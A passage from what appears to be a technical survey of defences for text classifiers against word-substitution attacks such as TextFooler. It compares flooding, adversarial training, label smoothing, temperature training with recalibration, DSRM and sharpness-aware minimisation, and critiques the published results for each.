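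Random variation between training runs is another possible cause. Zhu and Rao confirm that their results come from single runs, and Liu and colleagues give one number per method with no measure of spread. For plain flooding, the 2022 paper reports the best of several flood levels, so some of its score may reflect luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole 16-point gain on SST-2, unless repeated runs vary far more than the scores in Zhu and Rao's table.

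Training length fits more of the evidence than the other explanations. It accounts for the late rise in 2022 and the modest gain on BERT in 2025, and could account for the null result in 2023. It does not explain why accuracy fell for some of the newer models, or why PGD did so much better on MRPC in the later study.

A direct test would take fairly little compute. Researchers could train BERT on the full SST-2 dataset for ten epochs at five flood levels, with three random seeds each, and attack the checkpoint from every epoch. Based on the 2022 timings, the 15 training runs would take about 11 hours on one older graphics card, not counting the attacks. If the gain appeared only in the last epochs and across all the seeds, this would confirm the 2022 claim and explain why the gain did not appear in shorter experiments.

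### Flooding combined with adversarial training

Zhu and Rao had more success when they used flooding to correct robust overfitting, a problem in adversarial training where the loss on attacked test data rises while the loss on attacked training data keeps falling. In 2020, Rice and colleagues had described it in image classifiers, where it began after the learning rate dropped. Zhu and Rao looked for it in language models.

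They trained BERT on SST-2 for up to 100 epochs with FreeLB, TAVAT and InfoBERT, using ten search steps per batch. They measured robustness by perturbing the embeddings with ten-step PGD instead of replacing words, because textual attacks combine so many strategies that results from one may not apply to others. The loss on attacked training data approached zero within a few epochs, while the loss on attacked test data rose throughout training.

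Zhu and Rao tested whether the models had memorised the perturbed examples by running PGD again on the training set from new random starting points. Models trained with FreeLB and TAVAT still classified almost all of the attacked texts correctly, but their accuracy fell sharply when the attack took more than ten steps. The models had learned to withstand perturbations of the size used in training on texts they had already seen, but this robustness did not carry over well to new texts or stronger attacks.

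#### Dropout and weight decay

The researchers first tried two standard remedies for overfitting with FreeLB. One was to increase dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Between 0.1 and 0.4, higher dropout rates lowered the loss on attacked test data, but the loss still rose from epoch to epoch, and accuracy under PGD attack fell. At rates of 0.7 to 0.9, the loss decreased during training, but only because the model started from a high loss and never learned the task well.

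The other remedy was weight decay, which discourages large weights by adding a penalty to the loss:

J = J₀ + (λ / 2N) · Σ w²

Here J₀ is the original loss, N is the number of training examples and the sum runs over all the weights w. Zhu and Rao tried values of λ from 0.01 to 100. Small values made little difference. Values of 5 and 10 slightly reduced the loss on attacked test data in later epochs, but the loss still rose. The largest values made the model less accurate under attack.

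Unlike either method, flooding directly stops the model from reducing its training loss to zero. In adversarial training, it acts on the loss for the perturbed texts. With a flood level of b = 0.1, the loss on attacked test data stayed low throughout the 100 epochs for all three methods, and accuracy under PGD attack improved. The same happened with DeBERTa on AG News over ten epochs. As the flood level rose, the models fitted fewer of the perturbed training examples, which supports the idea that flooding works here by limiting memorisation.

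Part of the improvement in loss may reflect lower confidence, but accuracy under PGD attack also improved, so some predictions went from wrong to right.

#### Mixed results under TextFooler

Zhu and Rao then attacked the same kinds of models with TextFooler, keeping b at 0.1.

| Training method | SST-2, BERT | SST-2 with flooding | AG News, DeBERTa | AG News with flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | 8.94% | 11.93% | 26.00% | 26.60% |
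| TAVAT | 14.56% | 11.24% | 25.60% | 21.10% |
| InfoBERT | 6.31% | 6.77% | 27.50% | 29.50% |

Flooding helped FreeLB and InfoBERT and harmed TAVAT on both datasets. Most of these effects are small. On SST-2, which has 872 sentences, flooding led FreeLB to classify 26 more correctly, InfoBERT four more, and TAVAT 29 fewer. The changes for FreeLB and TAVAT are each about twice the standard error, but each score comes from a single training run, so they are only suggestive. The strongest pattern is TAVAT's decline on both datasets. Zhu and Rao suggest that TAVAT itself may cause the gap between the two kinds of attack, but they leave the question open.

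TAVAT without flooding was still the best method on SST-2, ahead of FreeLB with flooding. On AG News, InfoBERT with flooding scored highest, at 29.50%. Undefended DeBERTa scored 12.60%, so adversarial training provided most of the protection and flooding added two points at most.

A model's accuracy can also differ greatly between attacks on embeddings and attacks on words. On SST-2, models trained with FreeLB classified around 80% of test sentences correctly under PGD, which attacks embeddings, but only 8.94% under TextFooler, which attacks words.

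Robust overfitting under PGD also doesn't show that longer training makes a model more vulnerable to textual attacks. Zhu and Rao tracked robustness across epochs only with PGD, and note that such curves are difficult to produce with textual attacks. The rise in test loss under attack is therefore weak evidence that the 2022 comparison disadvantaged adversarial training by using the last of ten epochs. Measuring accuracy under TextFooler after every epoch would settle this too.

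Combining flooding with adversarial training loses flooding's main advantage, which is that it needs no perturbations. FreeLB with ten search steps still takes ten passes per batch. Flooding may make long adversarial training less harmful, but stopping after a few epochs would reduce computation and leave less time for robust overfitting to develop.

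## Do label smoothing and temperature scaling protect a classifier, or only mislead the attack?

Label smoothing and temperature scaling both change how confident a model becomes, and neither adds much to training time. In published tests, label smoothing gives modest protection that is probably genuine. Training at a high temperature appears to give far more, but about four fifths of that gain disappeared in the one study that corrected the model's confidence before attacking it. The model's extreme confidence had kept the attack from finding altered texts that the model misclassified.

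### A softer target for every text

Ordinary training sets a target probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so a model can always lower its loss by moving its raw scores further apart. Label smoothing removes this incentive by sharing a little of the target among all the classes. With K classes and a smoothing factor α, the targets are

correct class: 1 − α + α/K
every other class: α/K

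With two classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05. If p is the probability the model gives the correct class, the loss for one text becomes

−0.95 log p − 0.05 log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest, at about 0.199, when p = 0.95. The correct class's raw score is then ln 19, or about 2.94, above the other. If the gap between the scores grows to 6, the loss rises to 0.30, so training narrows the gap again.

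Label smoothing pulls the predicted probability for each text towards 0.95 separately, whereas a flood level applies only to the average loss of a batch. Label smoothing also works from the first gradient step, even in training runs too short for flooding to start.

Adversarial label smoothing, which Goibert and Dohmatob proposed for images in 2019, moves all of α from the correct class to the class with the lowest score. Despite its name, it doesn't perturb any inputs. When a two-class model classifies a text correctly, the wrong class has the lowest score, so the targets are 1 − α and α, the same as in standard smoothing with a factor of 2α. When the model misclassifies a text, the correct class has the lowest score and gets α back, so its target stays at 1 and the text is not smoothed.

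### Label smoothing under attack

Yang, Dan and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one that developed FAT, tested both versions on text in *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*. They fine-tuned BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller model derived from it, and attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset. Besides TextFooler, they used BAE, which, like BERT-Attack, takes substitutes from a pre-trained language model, and SemAttack, which uses the classifier's gradients.

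Their main experiments used strong smoothing (α = 0.45), which on a two-class task gives the correct class a target probability of 0.775 instead of 1. The table shows attack success rates against BERT with and without standard smoothing. Yelp contains restaurant reviews, and SNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another.

| Dataset | TextFooler | BAE | SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 96.38% → 88.92% | 57.11% → 53.42% | 86.41% → 54.05% |
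| AG News | 88.26% → 77.47% | 74.83% → 62.82% | 52.65% → 30.49% |
| Yelp | 99.32% → 92.90% | 55.35% → 45.14% | 93.55% → 36.17% |
| SNLI | 96.50% → 96.15% | 74.95% → 74.82% | 99.11% → 91.94% |

When the results are converted to accuracy under TextFooler, BERT improved from 3.3% to 10.2% on SST-2 and from 11.1% to 21.3% on AG News, but barely improved on SNLI. Its clean accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point on all four datasets.

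A smoothing factor of 0.1 gave nearly the whole gain on AG News under TextFooler, but only about a quarter of it on SST-2. Yang and colleagues found no further improvement above 0.45. Smoothing made some attacks more successful. For ALBERT, another relative of BERT, it raised BAE's success rate on SST-2 from 60.15% to 65.02%, although it cut TextFooler's on AG News from 77.66% to 56.72%. Adversarial smoothing performed about as well as standard smoothing on AG News and didn't help against TextFooler on SNLI.

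The gains were smaller when the training and test texts came from different datasets. When BERT was trained on SST-2 film reviews and tested on Yelp restaurant reviews, smoothing lowered TextFooler's success rate only from 99.57% to 98.27%. When BERT was trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI, smoothing lowered the rate from 94.82% to 92.79%. It made no difference when BERT was trained on one set of film reviews and tested on another.

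SemAttack's results may overstate how much smoothing protects a classifier. Yang and colleagues note that smoothing helps more against attacks that use gradients. Of the Yelp reviews that the smoothed model had classified correctly, SemAttack changed the label on only 36%. TextFooler, which has less information about the model, changed it on 93%, so most of those reviews could still be altered to fool the model. The comparison isn't exact because the two attacks allow different substitutions, but it suggests that smoothing partly disrupted SemAttack's search rather than removing the model's weaknesses.

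The altered texts that fooled the smoothed models were of slightly lower quality. On SST-2 under TextFooler, their average similarity to the original fell from 0.800 to 0.779. This could mean that the attack needed larger changes to succeed, or that it chose its changes less well.

Yang and colleagues also report that smoothing reduces overconfident mistakes, citing a fall in BERT's average confidence on successfully attacked SST-2 texts from 78% to 64%. But a model trained towards 77.5% confidence will be less confident on almost any text, so this doesn't show that smoothing lowers confidence on attacked texts in particular. It doesn't show good calibration either. A well-calibrated model is correct on about 90% of the texts it classifies with 90% confidence. BERT was right on 92% of unaltered SST-2 sentences, so a confidence of about 77.5% on them would be too low.

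Wang and Lin's 2025 benchmark independently supports label smoothing. Both standard and adversarial smoothing raised accuracy under TextFooler for all four models on all four classification datasets. Standard smoothing added an average of 5.7 percentage points for BERT, 6.0 for RoBERTa, 7.1 for DeBERTa and 4.5 for BGE-M3. PGD did about as well on BERT but added at most 1.2 points on the newer models. On multiple-choice questions, the gains from smoothing were below two points, and adversarial smoothing slightly reduced accuracy on CSQA.

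Wang and Lin tried five smoothing factors between 0.1 and 0.5 but don't say how they chose among them. If they used accuracy under attack on the test set, the scores for smoothing would be somewhat too high. The choice of factor also complicates any comparison between standard and adversarial smoothing. At α = 0.5 on a two-class task, adversarial smoothing sets a target of 0.5 for each class once the model classifies an example correctly, so training does nothing to keep that example on the correct side of the boundary. At lower settings, an advantage over standard smoothing may reflect only its doubled strength.

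### How extreme confidence hides a weakness

The attacks in this literature search by watching small changes in probability, and a single number can make those changes disappear. The temperature T divides every raw score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature below 1 makes the model more confident, and one above 1 makes it less confident. Neither changes the predicted class, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number keeps them in the same order.

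Suppose that the correct class leads by 6 in a two-class model, and that deleting one word reduces the lead to 5. The probability falls from 0.9975 to 0.9933. TextFooler can measure this drop and give the word a high rank. At T = 0.1 the leads become 60 and 50. Both probabilities are then so close to 1 that they round to exactly 1 at the usual 32-bit precision, and the attack gets the same probability whichever word it deletes.

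With two classes, changing the temperature can change the words' order of importance only through rounding, because the probability always rises and falls with the lead. At 32-bit precision, every lead above about 17 gives a probability of exactly 1. The attack can then still find a single substitution that flips the label, but it can't build up a series of small changes that would flip it together. With three or more classes, changing the temperature can reorder the words even without rounding, because the probability of the correct class depends on several scores at once.

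Extremely low confidence causes similar trouble. At a very high temperature, all probabilities approach 1/K, where K is the number of classes. If a two-class model's probabilities stay within 0.0000007 of 0.5, 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent only about a dozen values between 0.5 and the top of that range.

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, the dataset of film-review sentences that Wang and Lin call MR, and averaged results over three training runs. Lowering the finished model's temperature raised its accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 17.8% to 54.4% without changing its weights or predictions. PGD adversarial training, which changes the weights and takes considerable computation, reached only 19.9%.

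On AG News, the same trick raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8%, close to the 80.8% that BERT kept when Jin and colleagues changed words at random. The attacks and models were not identical, but we would expect similar results if extreme confidence makes the word ranking useless. Raina and colleagues also compared TextFooler's rankings for the ordinary and overconfident models directly and found a correlation of only 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

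A developer can also make a classifier extremely confident by accident. Raina and colleagues adapted DDi-AT, a recent form of adversarial training for images, to text. It appeared to triple accuracy under TextFooler, to 56.5%. They traced the improvement to gradient normalisation, a step in DDi-AT that rescales the gradient to the same length at every update. A likely reason is that a batch with almost no remaining loss then has as much influence as a difficult one, so training keeps pushing the class scores apart. Adding this step to ordinary fine-tuning raised average confidence on clean text from 97.1% to 99.96% and accuracy under TextFooler to 47.2%.

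### Recalibrating before the attack

An evaluator with access to the raw scores can undo extreme confidence without retraining. The simpler of the two procedures that Raina and colleagues propose works as follows:

1. Run the model on a labelled validation set and record its raw scores.
2. Find the temperature that gives the lowest average loss on those texts. This brings the model's confidence closer to its accuracy.
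3. Attack the model with its scores divided by that temperature.
4. Give the altered texts to the original model and count how many it still classifies correctly.

The last step works because the temperature doesn't affect the predicted class, so any text that fools the recalibrated model also fools the original. The table shows DeBERTa's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes under TextFooler.

| Model | Normal attack | After recalibration |
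|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Same model at a low temperature | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Fine-tuning with gradient normalisation | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| DDi-AT | 56.5% | 18.4% |
| PGD | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| PGD with gradient normalisation | 58.0% | 17.7% |

After recalibration, every model with extreme confidence falls back to about the level of ordinary fine-tuning. Plain PGD keeps its small gain, so recalibration doesn't make every defence look worse.

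The procedure didn't work for a model at a very high temperature, whose confidence stayed at almost exactly 50% after recalibration. Raina and colleagues suggest that the right temperature is hard to find because it must lie between 0 and 1. Another likely reason is that a small change in temperature hardly affects probabilities this close to 50%, so the search has almost no gradient to follow. An evaluator should therefore compare confidence with accuracy after step 2. For the overconfident model, average confidence fell from 99.98% to 90.4%, close to its clean accuracy of 89.0%.

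Their second procedure avoids this problem by searching for the temperature at which an attack on the validation set is most effective. It brought the underconfident model back to 17.8%. But the search has to repeat the attack at many temperatures, so Raina and colleagues recommend the simpler method as a minimum and the search when there is enough compute.

Other ways of recalibrating can mislead the attack further. Platt scaling, which fits a more flexible adjustment to the scores, raised the underconfident model's accuracy under TextFooler from 21.0% to 70.3%. Unlike a single temperature, it can change which class has the highest score, so texts that fool the adjusted model may not fool the original.

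A remote attacker may not have the raw scores. With two classes, the attacker could work out how far one score leads the other from an exact probability, but not from one that the service has rounded to 1. The attacker could instead attack a substitute model. Raina and colleagues found altered texts that fooled an ordinary DeBERTa and gave them to the DDi-AT model. It still classified 52.5% correctly, far more than the 18.4% it kept after recalibration. Extreme confidence can therefore obstruct an attacker with limited access. But a service could hide the same information by returning only the predicted label, and neither measure would make the classifier harder to fool.

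### What survives when training uses a high temperature

Lowering the temperature of a finished model changes only its reported confidence. Training at a high temperature changes the weights, so it could provide real protection. This method divides the raw scores by the temperature, T, before computing the loss, and the finished model predicts at the usual temperature of 1.

To reach a probability of 0.95 during training at T = 10, the correct class needs a lead of 29.4 instead of 2.94. When the model predicts at T = 1, that lead gives a probability that rounds to exactly 1. The attack gets no signal from any text for which the model gave the correct class a probability above about 85% during training.

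Label smoothing and training at a high temperature have opposite effects on a classifier's raw scores, although researchers often group them together as remedies for overconfidence. Smoothing limits how far the top class's score is above the others, while a high training temperature widens that gap. A model trained at a high temperature is therefore extremely confident unless its developer also uses a high temperature for prediction.

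Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes at a temperature of 200, with gradient normalisation to protect clean accuracy. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 56.6% in a normal attack and 26.8% after recalibration. A model trained at a temperature of 1 scored 18.8% after recalibration, so about 8 points of the apparent 38-point gain were genuine. Clean accuracy fell from 88.6% to 87.6%.

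The result under TextFooler varied considerably across the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. However, accuracy after recalibration also rose by 3 to 14 points under three other attacks. BERT and RoBERTa also gained 5 to 6 points under TextFooler at lower temperatures. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, since ten epochs at T = 1 gave the same accuracy under TextFooler as five.

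Even with its reduced score, temperature training beats adversarial training on this dataset. After recalibration, it had 26.8% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 19.9% for PGD and 19.5% for FreeLB, and it needed no perturbations. Combining it with PGD gave 24.6%, no better than using it alone.

The results on other datasets are less consistent. The table shows DeBERTa's recalibrated accuracy under TextFooler at T = 1 and at the best of the higher temperatures that Raina and colleagues tried. Choosing the best temperature slightly overstates the gains.

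| Dataset | T = 1 | Best higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 18.8% | 26.8% (T = 200) |
| CoLA | 5.4% | 9.2% (T = 10) |
| MRPC | 38.8% | 43.9% (T = 10) |
| QNLI | 20.7% | 23.5% (T = 50) |
| Emotion | 6.5% | 11.8% (T = 200) |
| AG News | 29.5% | 29.1% (T = 1.5) |

In CoLA, the classifier judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in Emotion, it sorts tweets into six emotions. The gain on Emotion came with a seven-point drop in clean accuracy. A temperature can also be too high for a dataset. At T = 50, accuracy on MRPC under TextFooler was below its starting level.

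On AG News, higher temperatures made the model less robust, and accuracy under TextFooler dropped to 23.5% at T = 20. But when Raina and colleagues used only 10,000 of the 96,000 training texts, T = 10 raised accuracy under the attack from 32.3% to 38.3%. They leave the reason to future work. Temperature training may suit small datasets better, although QNLI showed a small gain with about 105,000 training examples.

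It isn't clear why the method works. Raina and colleagues suggest that a larger gap between the raw scores puts each text further from the boundary between classes. But multiplying every score by ten makes every gap ten times larger without making any text harder to attack, because changing a word then also has ten times the effect on the scores. Robustness improves only if the gap grows faster than the effect of changing a word.

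Another possible explanation lies in how the loss treats texts that the model already classifies correctly. For a two-class model with a lead of g, the loss at temperature T is

log(1 + exp(−g/T))

At T = 1, a text with a logit lead of 6 influences the weight updates only about 0.5% as strongly as a text on the decision boundary. At T = 10, its influence is about 71% as strong. High-temperature training therefore keeps increasing the lead on texts the model already classifies correctly, which might make the model rely less on any single word. No experiment has tested this explanation.

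### Are the benchmark's largest gains real?

Wang and Lin included temperature training at T = 10 in their benchmark. Under TextFooler, it far outperformed every earlier defence on SST2, MR and MRPC for all four models. On SciTail, its lead was never more than five points, and TAVAT was slightly ahead for BERT. On SIQA's multiple-choice questions, its accuracy was 59.2%, below TAVAT (62.3%) and both kinds of label smoothing (59.8%). Wang and Lin also proposed TTSO++, a variant that adjusts the temperature for each text. The table shows results for BERT on SST2.

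| Defence | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.54% | 6.59% | 28.08% |
| Standard label smoothing | 91.76% | 12.25% | 39.21% |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.21% | 15.54% | 39.37% |
| Temperature training | 91.71% | 41.63% | 50.85% |
| TTSO++ | 91.76% | 43.27% | 53.27% |

If these figures reflect real robustness, changing one number in the loss gives BERT several times the protection of any adversarial training method in the benchmark on this dataset. Wang and Lin say temperature training corrects overconfidence by softening the model's predictions. That would be true if the finished model also predicted at T = 10, but at T = 1 its confidence would be inflated. The paper describes the high temperature only as part of training, and neither the main text nor the appendices report recalibrating any model before the attack.

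The best available comparison is on the film reviews that both studies used. It shows how many percentage points training at T = 10 added under TextFooler.

| Model | Raina and colleagues, recalibrated | Wang and Lin |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.9 | 31.3 |
| RoBERTa | 5.0 | 35.7 |
| DeBERTa | 4.4 | 37.9 |

The gains in the benchmark are six to nine times as large as those in the earlier study, although the dataset, temperature and attack were the same. Differences in training or attack settings could account for part of this. There must have been some, because the undefended BERT had 21.0% accuracy under TextFooler in the earlier study and 3.9% in the benchmark. Still, missing recalibration would produce a gap this wide in all three models.

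The query counts support the same conclusion. On SST2 under TextBugger, RoBERTa had 52.5% accuracy with adversarial label smoothing and 56.8% with temperature training, so the attack failed about equally often. But it made 49 queries per text against the smoothed model and 102 against the model trained at a high temperature. The higher count could occur if the attack found no substitution that lowered the probability of the correct label. It would then keep none of its changes, so it would never reach the limit on how far the text may differ from the original and could go on testing candidates.

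If a fifth of the 35-point gain on SST2 survived recalibration, as happened on Rotten Tomatoes at T = 200, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler would be about 14% instead of 41.63%, within the range of the two kinds of label smoothing. This is a rough estimate, but Wang and Lin have released their code, so other researchers can measure the actual figure.

TTSO++ has a further problem, because the paper describes it in two contradictory ways. It sets the temperature for each text by the formula

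T = T_base + α · H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the model is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely. Here α is a scaling factor, which Wang and Lin set to 0.5, and has nothing to do with label smoothing. When they introduce the method, they write that an uncertain prediction should get a lower temperature. The formula gives it a higher one, and their later discussion of the results agrees with the formula.

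The adjustment is tiny in either direction. With two classes, the entropy can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35. Yet TTSO++ beat the fixed temperature in all 32 combinations of model, classification dataset and attack, usually by one to three points. Such a consistent lead is unlikely to be chance, but it is surprising that changing the temperature by at most 3.5% would cause it. Training at a fixed temperature of 10.35 would show whether adapting to each text matters, but Wang and Lin don't report that comparison.

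### Label smoothing and flooding still need the check

No published study appears to have recalibrated a label-smoothed or flooded text classifier before attacking it. Raina and colleagues tested neither method.

On two-class tasks, the gains from label smoothing can be expected with good reason to persist. A smoothing factor of 0.1 keeps the lead near 2.94, far below the value of about 17 at which probabilities round to 1. The attack can also detect small changes in the lead more easily, since a drop from 2.94 to 1.94 lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.87. If anything, smoothing gives the attack a clearer signal than ordinary training does. The prediction is less certain for AG News, where smoothing had some of its largest effects, because with four classes even a moderate change in temperature can alter the word ranking.

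Flooding is harder to judge. It should limit confidence on average, but a few high-loss texts could keep the batch's average loss up while the others reached leads above 17, where the attack would get no signal. The undefended model could have the same problem after ten epochs of training. If so, recalibrating both models might even increase flooding's advantage.

The check needs little computation. Fitting the temperature takes one pass over a validation set. TextFooler made roughly 150 queries per text against Flooding-X on SST-2. At that rate, repeating the attack on 872 sentences would take about 130,000 forward passes, which is less computation than one epoch of fine-tuning.

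## Can robustness be trained by perturbing weights or reweighting examples instead of text?

Perturbing weights or reweighting examples can probably improve robustness to some extent, but most of the evidence comes from the groups that proposed the methods. DSRM changes how much each training text counts. In its developers' tests, it beat adversarial training in roughly half of PGD's training time, but two later papers reported weaker results. Sharpness-aware minimisation perturbs the model's weights, and made attacks less successful in one small text experiment. ROSE updates only some of the weights, and the Growth Bound Matrix penalises sensitivity to the input. Neither appears to have been tested independently, and Wang and Lin included none of the four methods in their benchmark.

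### DSRM changes how much each text counts

PGD perturbs every training text, so the model in effect trains on a shifted set of data. Gao and colleagues designed DSRM (distribution shift risk minimisation) to find a harmful shift without perturbing any text. It adjusts each text's importance, the number that multiplies its loss. Ordinary training gives every text the same importance. For each batch, DSRM works as follows:

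1. Set the importance of every text to 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the batch loss and take a trial step with a copy of the model.
3. Compute the copy's loss on a second batch, drawn from validation data held out of the training set.
4. Differentiate the held-out loss with respect to the importance of each text in the first batch. The result shows how much the held-out loss would rise if that text had counted slightly more in the trial step.
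5. Add a multiple of this gradient to the importances, so that texts that raise the held-out loss count more.
6. Return to the real model, compute the gradient of the reweighted loss on the first batch, and update the weights.

If the trial step is plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the gradient in step 4 has a simple form. With g_i as the gradient of the loss on text i, and g_val as the gradient of the held-out loss at the copy's weights, it is

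change in held-out loss per unit of importance = −η (g_val · g_i)

Gradient accordance is based on the same kind of dot product. Suppose η is 0.1 and g_val is (1, 0). A text with gradient (2, 0) gets −0.2, and a text with gradient (−1, 1) gets +0.1. If step 5 adds the gradient once, their importances become 0.8 and 1.1. DSRM therefore gives less weight to texts that agree with the held-out data and more weight to texts that conflict with it. Wrongly labelled texts would often be in the second group, which may be one reason clean accuracy falls on some datasets.

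Gao and colleagues explain the benefit differently, saying that training puts more emphasis on texts with a higher loss. Their derivation does support this. If the model stays fixed, the derivative of the batch loss with respect to a text's importance is that text's loss, so no trial step would be necessary. But the algorithm differentiates through the trial step, and a text with a high loss can lose importance if its gradient points in a similar direction to that of the held-out batch.

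The printed algorithm also never resets the copy to the real model's weights. Read literally, it would train the copy as an ordinary fine-tuned model alongside the real one, but the paper's text suggests a fresh trial step each time.

### How much time DSRM saves

The trial step and the real update each take one pass. The algorithm's held-out batch is twice as large as the training batch, so processing it takes about as much computation as two more passes. Step 4 then differentiates through an already computed gradient, which requires second derivatives. DSRM should therefore take more than four times as much computation as fine-tuning.

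Gao and colleagues measured less than that. The table shows their timings on one RTX 3090 graphics card. FreeLB++, which searches more widely than FreeLB, did best in Li and colleagues' 2021 benchmark.

| Seconds per epoch | Fine-tuning | DSRM | TAVAT | FreeLB | PGD | FreeLB++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 227 | 607 | 829 | 911 | 1,142 | 2,278 |
| IMDB | 371 | 1,013 | 1,439 | 1,558 | 1,980 | 3,802 |
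| AG News | 816 | 2,744 | 2,811 | 3,151 | 4,236 | 5,348 |

DSRM took 2.7 to 3.4 times as long as fine-tuning. Part of the difference from the count may be because graphics cards process large batches more efficiently, but the paper doesn't discuss this.

According to the abstract, DSRM cuts training time by up to 70% compared with the best adversarial training methods. This holds against FreeLB++ on SST-2 and IMDB, where the saving is 73%, but on AG News it is 49%. DSRM was also 1.9 times as fast as PGD on SST-2 and 2.0 times as fast on IMDB, in line with the claim of "approximately twice as fast". On AG News, it was only 1.5 times as fast as PGD and took almost as long as TAVAT. DSRM's training time is thus much closer to that of the faster forms of adversarial training than to that of flooding or label smoothing.

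### Accuracy under attack

The next table shows BERT's accuracy under TextFooler in the same paper, followed by its clean accuracy with and without DSRM.

| Dataset | No defence | PGD | FreeLB++ | DSRM | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 5.7% | 8.3% | 14.3% | 32.8% | 93.1% → 91.5% |
| QNLI | 5.8% | 14.3% | 16.4% | 27.6% | 90.6% → 90.1% |
| IMDB | 10.3% | 26.0% | 45.3% | 56.3% | 92.1% → 93.4% |
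| AG News | 28.6% | 36.8% | 51.5% | 62.9% | 93.9% → 93.5% |

DSRM beat FreeLB++ by 11 to 19 points, more than sampling error could explain. It also had the highest accuracy under BERT-Attack and TextBugger on every dataset, except that FreeLB was one point ahead on QNLI under BERT-Attack. Under TextFooler, it led Flooding-X by only 4.4 points on SST-2 and 2.0 on QNLI.

A single setting controls how much the importances can change. Small values improved both clean accuracy and robustness. Larger values made the model much more robust but reduced clean accuracy.

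Adversarial training might do better with more computation than these tests used. When Gao and colleagues varied the number of search steps in FreeLB on IMDB, its accuracy peaked at about 30 steps under TextFooler and about 40 under BERT-Attack. With that many steps, FreeLB would take far longer to train than DSRM.

Nobody appears to have recalibrated a DSRM model before attacking it, so part of its gain could come from misleading the attack. The loss curves are some evidence against this, because DSRM's test loss stayed close to its training loss, while the fine-tuned model's test loss kept rising. An extremely confident model would have a very high loss on each text it misclassified.

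### Why the theoretical bound doesn't cover the algorithm

Gao and colleagues describe DSRM as minimising an upper bound on the adversarial loss, which is the average loss after each text receives its worst allowed perturbation. The theory supports this description, but the algorithm solves a different problem.

The theory uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. If an attack moves every text's embeddings by at most ε, the distribution of attacked texts lies within ε of the original one. The worst distribution within that distance must therefore have at least as high a loss as the attacked texts:

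adversarial loss ≤ worst loss over all distributions within distance ε

This holds as long as the distributions can include altered texts. The practical version only reweights the clean training texts, so the bound no longer follows.

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.01 on every clean text, but a small perturbation of each text can raise its loss to 3. The adversarial loss is then 3, while the weighted average of the clean losses stays at 0.01 however the example weights change. Letting the example weights add up to a larger total would raise that number, but only by multiplying the same clean losses, which give no information about altered text.

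The algorithm also treats all pairs of training texts as equally far apart. Moving probability from one text to another should count as a large move if their embeddings are far apart, so a small ε would permit only a slight change in their importance. Gao and colleagues justify the simplification by its results, so the case for DSRM rests only on experiments.

### Weaker results from other groups

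Two papers from outside the group that developed DSRM include it as a comparison. Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024), whose *SemRoDe* defence trains on attacked texts, found no gain in robustness with DSRM's original clipping value, so they changed it. This value is probably the adversarial-loss threshold in DSRM's appendix, set between 0.8 and 1.5, above which training truncates the importances. If so, DSRM may need careful tuning, and the published timings don't include the time for it.

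*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) lists accuracies of 36.5% to 45.9% for DSRM on AG News under three attacks. Gao and colleagues originally reported 58.6% to 69.4% under the three attacks they used. Different attack settings could explain some of the gap, but the two ranges don't even overlap. DSRM may still beat fine-tuning, but these results give little support for an 11-point lead over FreeLB++.

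Later work also uses differences between examples. *SALMAN* (2025) ranks texts by how robust a language model is around each one, and reports that adding this ranking to an existing robust training method makes the model more resistant to attack. The ranking therefore supplements robust training rather than replacing it.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation perturbs the weights

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights around which the loss stays low. Foret and colleagues introduced it in 2020 to improve accuracy on ordinary test data. Its objective has the same form as adversarial training, but the perturbation applies to the model's weights θ:

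min over θ of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε) ]

Here ε is the change in the weights and ρ limits its size. SAM approximates the inner maximum with one step:

1. Compute the gradient g of the batch loss at the current weights.
2. Move the weights uphill by a distance of ρ, to θ + ρ g/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at this point.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with the second gradient.

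SAM needs two passes per batch, about twice the computation of fine-tuning and a third of what PGD needs with five search steps.

For small ρ, the loss at the perturbed point is about L(θ) + ρ‖g‖. SAM therefore penalises steep slopes, much as flooding is supposed to do implicitly, but it uses the same batch for both gradients and works from the first training step. For the loss ½(x² + 10y²) at x = y = 1, the ordinary gradient is (1, 10). With ρ = 0.05, SAM's gradient is about (1.005, 10.50), which is 5% larger in the steep direction and 0.5% larger in the shallow one.

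*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) argues that sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which perturbs the weights during training, should also help against altered inputs. A layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W produces Wx. Changing the input by δ adds Wδ to the output, and changing the weights by Δ adds Δx, so later layers have to tolerate a disturbance in either case. But SAM applies one change to the weights for the whole batch, whereas an attacker chooses a separate change for each text.

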